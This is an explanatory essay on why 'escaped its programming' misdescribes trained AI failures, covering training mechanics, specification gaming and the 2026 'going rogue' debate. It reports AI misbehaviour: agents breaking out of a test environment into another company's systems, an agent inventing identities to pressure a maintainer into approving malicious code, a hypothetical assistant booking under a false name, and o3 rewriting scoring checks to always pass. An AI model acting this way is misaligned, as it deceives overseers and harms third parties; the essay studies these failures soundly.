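# Why "escaped its programming" misdescribes how trained AI systems fail

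## How a trained AI system comes to behave as it does

People often say that an artificial intelligence (AI) system "went rogue" or "escaped its programming" when it does something harmful that its makers did not want. This description, here called the escape frame, implies that somebody wrote a program telling the system to behave correctly and that the system broke away from it. The main alternative, the training account, explains an AI failure by what training reinforced and how the reinforced behaviour generalised (carried over to situations outside the training). The choice between them affects where engineers look for a repair and whom courts hold responsible, and it depends on how developers make these systems. The word "programming" fits some parts of an AI product very well, but is a rather poor description of the part that produces the behaviour.

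### Typed rules and trained numbers

In ordinary software, a person writes the rules. A payroll program withholds 20% of a salary because a programmer wrote a line containing that figure, and if the figure is wrong, someone can find the line and change it.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no line of code that dictates its behaviour. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as learning to do tasks from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. The model converts text into numbers, puts them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and produces a list of probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks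 a token, adds it to the text and runs the arithmetic again. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error in the model's output. After enough changes, the model can translate French or repair a broken spreadsheet formula, though no person chose its weights.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that such models "aren't programmed directly by humans" and work out their own strategies during training. A person cannot simply read these strategies, and Anthropic said it did not understand how its models do most of the things they do.

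The closest thing a trained model has to "programming" is its weights, and these produce its bad behaviour in the same way as its good behaviour. Developers also write instructions in plain English, sometimes at great length, but these enter the model as more input text. They make some outputs more likely and others less likely, but they are not executed like a line of code in a payroll program.

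### The parts that are still code

An AI product still contains plenty of ordinary programming. People wrote the training procedure, the program that feeds in examples and works out each adjustment to the weights. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts this procedure as part of the designers' specification, along with the environment the system practises in and the function that computes its reward. Mistakes in any of these three parts are human errors.

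The grader, which scores the system's attempts during training, can be code too. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reproduces a one-line grader from nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gives 1.0 if the model's answer equals the known answer and 0.0 otherwise. That line does exactly what its author typed, but the same is not true of the model trained with it.

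The system's behavior also depends on the software around the finished model. This software, called a harness or scaffolding, turns a text generator into an agent that can edit files or browse the web. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found harnesses ranging from about a hundred lines to around a million. All of them had to handle the same decisions, including which tools the model may use, how much it keeps in memory and which actions need permission. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) follows one request through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The harness checks that the agent may access the folder, loads a file of project notes, uses the approval settings to determine whether each change needs the user's consent, and then writes a log. Given the same inputs and settings, the harness makes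 the same decisions every time.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) treats an instruction in a project file as a preference, a permission rule as a control, and a sandbox (an isolated environment in which the model's actions are meant to have no effect outside) as a boundary that the operating system enforces. Organisations that put their standards only into the instruction file, according to the handbook, "have documented an intention". An agent that gets past a sandbox has therefore escaped a real barrier, but that barrier is outside the model and was not what made it behave well or badly.

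### How the weights get their values

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The model sees billions or trillions of examples, and the training signal (the score, reward or example used to adjust a model) is the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are a common kind of text. To get answers, developers continue training on example conversations between a user and an assistant. This is still imitation, because the training signal depends only on how well the model's output matches the example reply, not on whether it is true or kind.

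Reinforcement learning uses a score in place of an example. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that starts out switching a heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and each adjustment raises the probability of the choices that led to more reward. After many rounds it switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. A person wrote the reward, but the thermostat learned this rule through training because following it was a good way to earn that reward.

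Most of what people ask a chatbot has no objective measure of a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead asks people which of two answers they prefer and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores corresponds to the chance that a person would prefer the first, which is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if the first is 2 points higher. People judge only a sample of answers, and the chatbot is then trained on the reward model's predictions of their judgments. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose approach later ones followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 to train the chatbot against it. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", and developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting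 model, so that the chatbot does not learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

When a computer can check the work, developers can train without a reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes it as training against a program instead of a learned judge. In mathematics, the program compares the model's answer with the known one. For computer code, it runs a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the reward as either 0 or 1. In a popular version of the method, the model answers the same question several times, and each score is compared with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then adjusts the weights to make answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less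 likely. Because the reward depends only on passing the check, an answer that passes for a bad reason gets the same 1 as an answer that passes for a good one.

A commercial model goes through many rounds of this training. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, the model that made verifiable rewards famous, took about 5% as much computing time as pretraining its base model, and the share has grown since. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models separately, then train one final model to reproduce them all; Kimi K3 had nine specialists. Behaviour in the finished product can come from any of these stages, or from several at once.

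### One adjustment, worked through

The arithmetic of a single step is simple enough to do by hand. Take an invented boat-racing system with only two things it can do. It can finish the race, which earns a reward of 10, or it can circle in a lagoon collecting bonus points, which earns 12. The designers want it to finish. At the moment it finishes 90% of the time and circles 10% of the time. (The case is not far-fetched: *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) recalls an agent in the game CoastRunners that circled for points and never completed the course.)

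Behind the two probabilities stand two scores, one for each action. A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact rule for adjusting the scores in this setting:

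change in an action's score = step size × probability of the action × (its reward − the mean reward)

With a step size of 1, the numbers come out as follows.

- The mean reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2.
- The score for finishing changes by 0.9 × (10 − 10.2) = −0.18.
- The score for circling changes by 0.1 × (12 − 10.2) = +0.18.

The gap between the scores has moved by 0.36 in favour of circling. Under softmax, this multiplies the odds of circling by e^0.36, or about 1.43. The odds rise from 0.111 (1 to 9) to 0.159, which is a probability of 0.159 ÷ 1.159, or about 13.7%.

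Each time the step is repeated, the boat's chance of circling rises, first to 20.4%, then 32.9%, then 54.2%. After four adjustments, a boat that nearly always finished the race circles more often than not, and a fifth adjustment raises the chance above 76%.

The probability of finishing fell even though finishing earned 10 every time, because the adjustment depends on whether a reward is above or below the mean. The calculation uses only two probabilities, two rewards and a step size. The designers wanted a boat that finishes, but their wish could affect this step only through the rewards they chose. Had they set the reward for circling at 8, the same formula would have lowered the probability of circling from 10% to 7.2%.

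The toy example leaves out two complications that matter for real systems. First, it uses the true probabilities of both actions, whereas a real training run estimates them from a sample of attempts. An action the system never tries is therefore never rewarded, however large the reward would have been. Second, the toy example gives each action its own score. In a language model, all behaviour runs through the same weights, so an adjustment that makes one output more likely can make others more likely too, including in conversations where no reward applied.

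OpenAI traced a harmless instance of this in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A later analysis found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. One of the training rewards was meant to encourage that personality. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, it found that this reward favoured the answers with them in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, which it had not known. The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, but during training goblin mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without that setting. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, helped by the reuse of the model's own answers containing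 goblins as training examples. The similar increases make this likely but don't prove it. The evidence that the reward favoured creature words is stronger, because OpenAI could compare the reward's scores directly.

### Four standards for calling behaviour wrong

The circling boat did the wrong thing by one measure and scored highly by another. Arguments about AI failures often go wrong because each side uses a different measure and neither says which. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* separates doing what a person instructs from doing what the person intends, with King Midas as the standard example of someone who got exactly what he asked for. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes between the objective designers have in mind, the objective they actually build in, and the objective that best describes what the system then does.

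Four standards are enough to classify most failures. The first is the instruction, meaning the words a user or operator gave the system on that occasion. The second is the training signal, which usually stops operating once training ends, so judging an act by it means asking whether the act would have scored well. The third is the intended goal, which is what the designers wanted the system to do, whether or not the training signal captured it. The fourth is outside rules, such as laws, contracts, a website's terms or an employer's permissions, which apply however the system was trained or instructed.

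Suppose a customer asks a booking assistant for a table at a restaurant that allows each customer one open booking, and this customer already has one. The assistant's makers wanted it to get people tables without deceiving anyone, but they trained it with a checker that gave 1 if a confirmation email arrived and 0 if none did. The assistant invents a second customer, books under the false name and reports success.

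The AI system followed the instruction and did what would have earned full reward in training, but it also broke the restaurant's rule and did something its makers never wanted. The fact that it did what it was told and trained to do does not settle whether the act was acceptable.

If the assistant instead writes back that the restaurant will not take a second booking, the customer has no table and the checker would have given 0. The makers hoped for this behaviour, but training of this kind would push against it. In another case, the customer has no other booking, but eight o'clock is full, so the assistant books six. The email arrives, the checker gives 1, and the booking breaks none of the restaurant's rules, but the customer did not get the time she asked for.

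Identifying the standard a system failed to meet does not identify the cause of the failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that we should trace an observed failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some mixture of them, rather than automatically blame the objective. In the case of the false name, the specification seems the likely cause, because the checker looked only for an email. If the checker had also penalized false names and the assistant had used one anyway, the cause would more likely be what the model learned in training and how that carried over to this restaurant. If the model had asked for Friday but a bug in the harness had sent Thursday, the fault would be in ordinary code, which a programmer could inspect and correct.

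## What the phrase "escaped its programming" claims

People who say that an AI system escaped its programming rarely spell out what they mean. If we take the phrase literally, four things have to be true:

1. A program specified the right behaviour.
2. The system followed that program until some moment of departure.
3. The departure began in the system, and not in the way people made it.
4. The remedy is to make the system obey again, or to contain it.

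A person can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. An engineer might want a stronger sandbox, for example, but think the rest are nonsense. Ordinary software is a fair place to start testing all of the claims, because there a program does exist and anyone with access can read it.

### A bug and a broken chip

Suppose a payroll program contains a table of month lengths, and the programmer typed 28 for February. The program rejects any timesheet dated after the last day the table allows for that month. For three years every payslip is right. Then the program rejects every timesheet for 29 February, and the staff lose a day's pay.

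The computer executed the same line in the same way on the 28th and the 29th, even though the result looks to the staff like a departure. The programmer intended the right behaviour, and the manual may have described it, but the program never specified it. The results went wrong when the date changed, but the error had been in the program since somebody typed the number. The computer was following its program throughout, so making it follow the program again can't be the fix. Disconnecting it might keep the wrong payments from going out, which is worth doing, but a person still has to add a rule for leap years.

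The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) distinguished "errors of functioning" from "errors of conclusion". An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion can arise only once somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that types "0 = 1" all day may be working as designed. The payroll bug is an error of conclusion because its output is wrong only when the staff read it as their pay.

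The escape frame fits errors of functioning much better. If a failing memory chip flips one binary digit, a stored tax rate of 20% can become 52%. All four premises roughly hold here: the program specified the right behaviour, the machine followed it until a definite moment, the trouble started inside the machine, and replacing the chip fixes it. Yet hardly anyone would say that the payroll system had gone rogue, because people seem to reserve that phrase for machines that are working.

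The claim that a program specified the right behaviour is weaker for a trained model than for the payroll bug, because nobody wrote the rules that the model follows. It is also doubtful that the model departs from its programming at a particular moment, since a finished model's weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. A sudden change in its behaviour usually means that the input changed, as on the leap day, or that the random choice of tokens produced an unlikely result.

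The claim that the departure began in the system is harder to dismiss. A model's habits come from training, but often no person chose them or knew about them, so there is some reason to say they started in the machine.

### Lovelace's engine and Turing's pupil

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine could not originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

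If that is true of every machine, no machine can escape its programming, because it does only what people ordered it to do. Turing attacked the further conclusion that a machine can never do anything its makers did not expect.

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to credit the engine with more. But machines often surprised him, he wrote, largely because he worked out what to expect from them hastily and carelessly. Those who think a machine cannot surprise anyone are assuming that a person who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. As a demonstration, he had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to a number they had not tried.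 The program did not learn or depart from its instructions, so surprise alone is poor evidence that a machine has escaped its programming.

Turing then proposed building a simple "child" machine that would learn partly by reward and punishment. A reward would make the events leading up to it more likely to happen again, which is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. He had taught one such machine a few things this way, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

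Turing saw that the idea of a learning machine might seem paradoxical. If a machine's rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can learning change them? He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed, while the rules that learning changes have "only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In a modern AI system, the training code is fixed in this sense and the weights change. Saying that a model "escaped its programming" usually confuses the two.

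Turing also expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He noted that learned processes do not give a hundred per cent certainty of result. He treated the teacher's ignorance and this uncertainty as ordinary features of a machine that learns, not as signs that something had broken.

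### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it.

Wiener's main example was a checkers program developed at IBM. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to things like the number of pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games to work out which weights went with winning, then plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly beat its programmer. He concluded that these machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

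Wiener was already using the word "escape" in 1960, but he meant escape from control. The checkers program did nothing that its code ruled out. Its maker could no longer foresee its moves and correct them in time. Wiener allowed that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so only long after it had finished the job, when their criticism would be useless.

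The disasters he imagined follow the same pattern. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity keeps making bottles until the unsaleable stock bankrupts its owner, who should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games when to press the button in a real war wins on points at the cost of national survival, because the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son.

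The machines in these stories do what they were programmed to do. The bottle factory's program specified the wrong behaviour, and stricter obedience would only have produced more bottles. The idea of escape is still partly right, since an owner able to stop the line in time would have kept his money. Wiener addressed both problems when he wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it need to be certain that the purpose they give it is the one they "really desire".

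He had been saying something like this for years. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts a rejected article he wrote for the New York Times in 1949, predicting that machines would do what people asked for, not what they should ask for. In an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

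Wiener was not entirely consistent. His 1960 article also compares intelligent machines to the clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his Roman master, and it takes seriously Samuel Butler's Victorian prophecy that machines would rule over people. Both ideas are much closer to the escape frame, but Wiener's argument about bottles and war games does not depend on them.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in the journal Science that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction (Turing's "error of functioning"). He added that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer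 specified.

This is a strong reply to the idea that a machine might rebel, but it doesn't address the bottle factory example, because the factory also has no will and carries out an intention its owner specified in advance.

The phrase "subsidiary intentions" also has to cover results that the programmer did not specify directly. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* had reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the author of its program. It needed only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors whose correct weights were unknown. Samuel supplied a procedure for finding good weights, and the program used it to find them. He wanted the program to win, so it did no harm to call those weights derived from his intentions. But the circling boat's behaviour also derived from rules that people specified, and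 they did not intend it to circle. A machine's apparent intentions can therefore differ from its programmer's without any malfunction.

Samuel was still critical of Wiener two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He thought more highly of a 1952 paper in which Wiener argued that machines threaten people as an embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not through any independent will. That argument seems little different from the bottle factory example.

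### The 2026 quarrel over "going rogue"

The argument resumed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and other developers disclosed incidents of their own. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* collects some of the early coverage. The Hill reported that OpenAI's agents "went rogue", and the Associated Press joked that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, had warned us. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* mentions hundreds of "breathless headlines".

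Several academics objected to the phrase, for different reasons. In *'Going rogue'*, a column for Fortune, Ahmed (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that such language makes the challenge of control "much harder than it already is". Discussing an Anthropic case on a BBC programme, Seth also said that the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

That goes too far in the other direction. The same column describes a case that the UK's AI Security Institute investigated, in which an agent running on an Anthropic model invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had seen this kind of deception "without specific prompting". Whichever incident Seth had in mind, telling an agent to get a result is not the same as telling it to use every means that works. A criticism he made a month later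 was better justified. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) reports that he accused the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel of confusing a program with a person, after Patel retold the Hugging Face story as the rise and fall of three agent "civilizations".

Kate Crawford, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, was worried about responsibility. Ahmed borrows her phrase "accountability laundering" and quotes remarks she made in Barcelona earlier in the year, before the summer's incidents. She described a shell game in which the designer, the deployer, the business client and the end user can each say that nobody really knows yet who is responsible. Better vocabulary would not necessarily stop this, because a company could describe its training process accurately and still plead that no one could have known what it would produce.

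Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the companies benefit from the word. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she calls the rogue story a "convenient framing" that absolves OpenAI while making its models look extremely powerful. The mathematician Ann Dooms, writing for the Brussels university VUB, also argues that OpenAI encouraged the framing by reporting the events as though the models were the main actors.

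Dooms also argues that this happened because the agents could improve their score through undesirable actions without anyone noticing, and because the environment meant to isolate them had holes. In her view, inadequate scoring and detection systems were enough to cause this, even without malicious intentions on the agents' part. She suggests a better reward function, or perhaps a whole new way of developing agents.

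The computer scientist Cal Newport also rejects the rogue story, but he explains the failure differently. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, he argues that because language models learn to produce plausible text, they can produce plausible plans that a person would not consider acceptable. A junior engineer asked to break into a test server understands that the point is to assess the server's security. A language model might instead output a plan to steal the answers, because such a plan could easily appear in text. The harness then carries out the plan, returns the result to the model, prompts it for the next step and repeats the process, in this case reportedly for days with nobody checking. Newport considers the later stages of training too crude to instil human norms, so he thinks developers should not rely on this kind of agent at all. He calls running one unmonitored with hacking tools "spectacularly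 negligent".

If Dooms is right, better scoring should make such behaviour less likely. Newport's account implies that better scoring will help only a little, and that the trouble lies in using a language model's plans to control powerful tools. His account seems weaker in describing the models as unpredictable, because behaviour that reinforcement learning has rewarded is not random. An engineer who knows the scoring rule can at least guess at some of it beforehand.

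Newport compares these agents to a dog with a weedwhacker (a garden trimmer) strapped to it. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, Newport argues, nobody should lament that it went rogue, because the stupid part was strapping the trimmer on. The analogy is hard to fault as a way of assigning blame, but it doesn't explain why the dog jumped the fence, which is a reasonable question for the neighbours to ask.

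Milton Mueller had made a more sweeping argument in February 2026, months before the Hugging Face break-in, in a post for the Internet Governance Project. He was responding to a newspaper story about an AI application that "bullied" an engineer who had rejected its code. Mueller says that when he has reviewed AI companies' safety research, the evidence of autonomy has disappeared once he could see the training, the instructions and the test set-up. He says he finds specialised instructions, often with conflicting objectives, in an experiment designed to produce something that looks like autonomy. He wants researchers to stop looking for autonomy, to study how flaws in particular applications cause harm and who should be liable, and to rename the field "software liability research".

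Mueller's demand that researchers disclose their set-ups is a good one, and some staged tests probably look less alarming once they do. The summer's incidents are harder for him to explain. Nobody had set up the Hugging Face test to demonstrate autonomy, and in the case of the invented identities, nobody had given an instruction to deceive. The new name is also a problem, because people can't divide up responsibility for harm without knowing what a system tends to do when it has a difficult goal and access to real tools. Much of the research Mueller wants to redirect is meant to find that out. One of his examples, the faulty CrowdStrike update, involved conventional software, in which engineers can look for the lines of code that caused the failure.

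### "Rogue" as a word for conduct

These objections do not apply to "rogue" when it means acting without authorisation. Banks call an employee who makes unauthorised trades a rogue trader. The term means that the trader exceeded his permission, and it leaves the cause open. An inquiry may well conclude that the bank's bonus scheme rewarded risky trades. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers can be rogue in this sense even if the break-in would have earned full reward in training. "Escaped" can also be accurate if it means that the agent got out of a sandbox.

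Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* says that safety researchers use "gone rogue" to mean, roughly, that a system games a badly specified objective or takes an unexpected route to a goal, without implying that it is conscious. Tom's Guide is a consumer technology site, and the article names no researchers who use the phrase this way, but the usage makes sense.

The phrase requires an actual limit that the agent broke. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, complains that people call agents "rogue" for actions that were unexpected but not restricted. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed outside databases, including government ones, he argued that the company did not appear to have forbidden this. The principle is sound, but he infers the lack of a restriction largely from a tweet in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a review, which is thin evidence.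 Limits set by others also matter. If an agent gets into a database without the owner's permission, the access is unauthorised whether or not OpenAI prohibited it.

The cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley gave the press perhaps the clearest case against the word. In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, Bode quotes him as saying that the models received an objective, worked in an environment designed to reward successful hacking, and "pursued that objective further than their operators anticipated". Buckley considers this fundamentally different from deciding to rebel.

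In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepts almost all of Buckley's facts but calls the conclusion "deeply misleading". The model kept its objective, which was to maximise its score on OpenAI's test, but the machine in the classic thought experiment about dangerous AI also keeps its objective. A reader commenting on Newport's post made the same point about the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that follows its order to make paperclips without regard to anything its makers forgot to specify. It does enormous damage without ever rebelling. Haggstrom is right that we can infer very little about how dangerous a system is from the fact that it did not rebel. Wiener's bottle factory is a smaller example of the same problem.

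It is difficult to find anyone who holds the escape frame in full. Haggstrom, who defends the word "rogue" most carefully, concedes that the model never swapped its objective for one of its own. Newport writes that many people now see these incidents as evidence that AI systems are developing minds of their own and ignoring their makers' wishes, but he names none of them. Patel's retelling, with its "brave comrades" and "underground brotherhood", probably comes closest, but even a story about rebels need not claim that somebody once wrote a correct program for them to rebel against.

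The frame is mostly headline shorthand. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* advises reporters on how to avoid hyping the supposed humanity of machines. A writer can drop the word "rogue" without thinking the systems are safe. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) adds directly under the title that they still pose risks. The shorthand is a problem because it leaves readers to fill in the rest. Someone who sees only "AI agent goes rogue" will probably wonder what the agent wanted and how well it was contained, but has no particular reason to ask how it was being scored.

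## Specification gaming: doing what was rewarded instead of what was wanted

A lot of strange AI behaviour makes sense once you know the scoring rule. Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective but defeats its purpose. When the objective is a reward, researchers call this reward hacking. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind compared it to a student copying a classmate's homework. The teacher gives marks for right answers in the hope that students will learn the material, but a student who copies gets the marks without learning it. The team had by then collected around 60 examples from AI research.

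### Bugs, accidents and incompetence

A system that games its specification scores well without doing what its designers wanted, which distinguishes this failure from most others. An incompetent system does badly on both counts. For example, a cleaning robot that cannot find the kitchen leaves it dirty and earns no reward. An accident, such as the robot knocking over a vase, does harm without improving the score, so training does not make it more common. In specification gaming, the unwanted behaviour produces the high score, so further training tends to strengthen it.

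Bugs are harder to separate from specification gaming, because a system can learn to exploit a bug. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. The sliding was specification gaming, but a bug in the simulator's physics allowed it.

Not every unexpected solution is specification gaming. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a pivotal move that surprised experts. Its designers were delighted because they wanted it to win. Krakovna and colleagues place such successes on the same spectrum as the failures and say there is no objective way to tell them apart. The judgement depends on what the designers wanted. Exploiting a loophole in a game is not a failure if the researcher only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise the score.

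### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy, in their terms, is a complete rule for how a system acts, including any probabilities it uses. The true reward scores what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the one they train with. If J(π) is the total reward that a policy π earns on average, a proxy is hackable when there are two policies, π and π′, for which

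J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. The table compares three policies under two simplified rewards.

| What the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy A (pays for the attic) | Proxy B (pays for the attic and bedroom) |
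|---|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Proxy A is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic gains a point on the proxy but loses a point of true reward. Proxy B ignores the kitchen but isn't hackable, because no switch among the eight possible sets of rooms raises it while lowering the true reward. So a designer can sometimes safely leave things out of a proxy.

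That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the bedroom and kitchen nine days in ten and does nothing on the tenth. It averages 0.9 on proxy B and 1.8 in true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, proxy B rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is true in general. Once the possible policies include every mixture of probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total and so can't be used to compare them. This is because a policy's total is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. Outside these cases, some small shift in those frequencies will raise one total and lower the other. The result still holds when only policies close to the best possible proxy score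 are considered. But with a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, as proxy B does for the eight fixed plans.

This theorem establishes that a harmful change of policy exists, but leaves open whether training would ever find it. The definition also counts changes that nobody worries about. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because a robot could, in principle, lose proxy reward by solving climate change instead. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and they noted in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice.

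*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding standard. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward while the system follows some ordinary policy. In the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, hacking occurs only if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the ordinary policy. This seems closer to what people mean by the term, because the measure looked sensible under normal behaviour and maximising it made things worse than before.

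### The boat race, 2016

In 2016 OpenAI ran reinforcement learning experiments on video games using Universe, its software for training and measuring AI agents. One of the games was CoastRunners, the boat race that the earlier worked example is based on. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers wanted an agent that finished the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats.

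CoastRunners gave points for hitting targets along the route but did not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers included it in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. This was a reasonable assumption because people playing a racing game generally intend to race, so a player with many points has probably gone round the course as well.

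During training, the boat-racing agent learned to circle in an isolated lagoon and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

### The upside-down block, 2017

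A year later, Popov and colleagues trained a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the researchers rewarded the arm based on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block, apparently to check that the arm had put it down somewhere high. The arm instead learned to flip the red block over, so that its bottom face pointed up.

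This worked because flipping a red block raises its bottom face about as high as stacking it on a blue block of the same size does, one block's height above the table. The boat got more reward in the lagoon than it did by racing, but here the reward may have been the same for the right result and the wrong one, and flipping a block is much easier than stacking it.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding two conditions to the specification: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. They note that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. Replacing the formula with a human judge does not remove the problem either. In another 2017 experiment, people watched a simulated hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like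 a grasp. A more familiar example is the flattery that GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chatbots, produced in 2025, which also won human approval for the wrong reason.

### What METR found in 2025

Specification gaming spread beyond toy settings with language models. METR, an evaluation organisation, tests AI models on programming and AI research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports mainly on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

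In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The test software calculated the correct answer, then ran and timed o3's program and compared the two results. The program o3 wrote searched the running test software for the answer that the software had already calculated, and returned it. It also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. The program appeared correct and almost infinitely fast, although it had done none of the calculation. In another task, o3 replaced the equality check in the scoring code with one that always returned true.

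METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, the larger of two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it was more than 43 times as common, at about 30% of runs, and on one problem o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher because RE-Bench let the model see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder and METR ran them with different surrounding software.

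After o3 produced the plan for the graphics program, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its actions were in line with what the user wanted.

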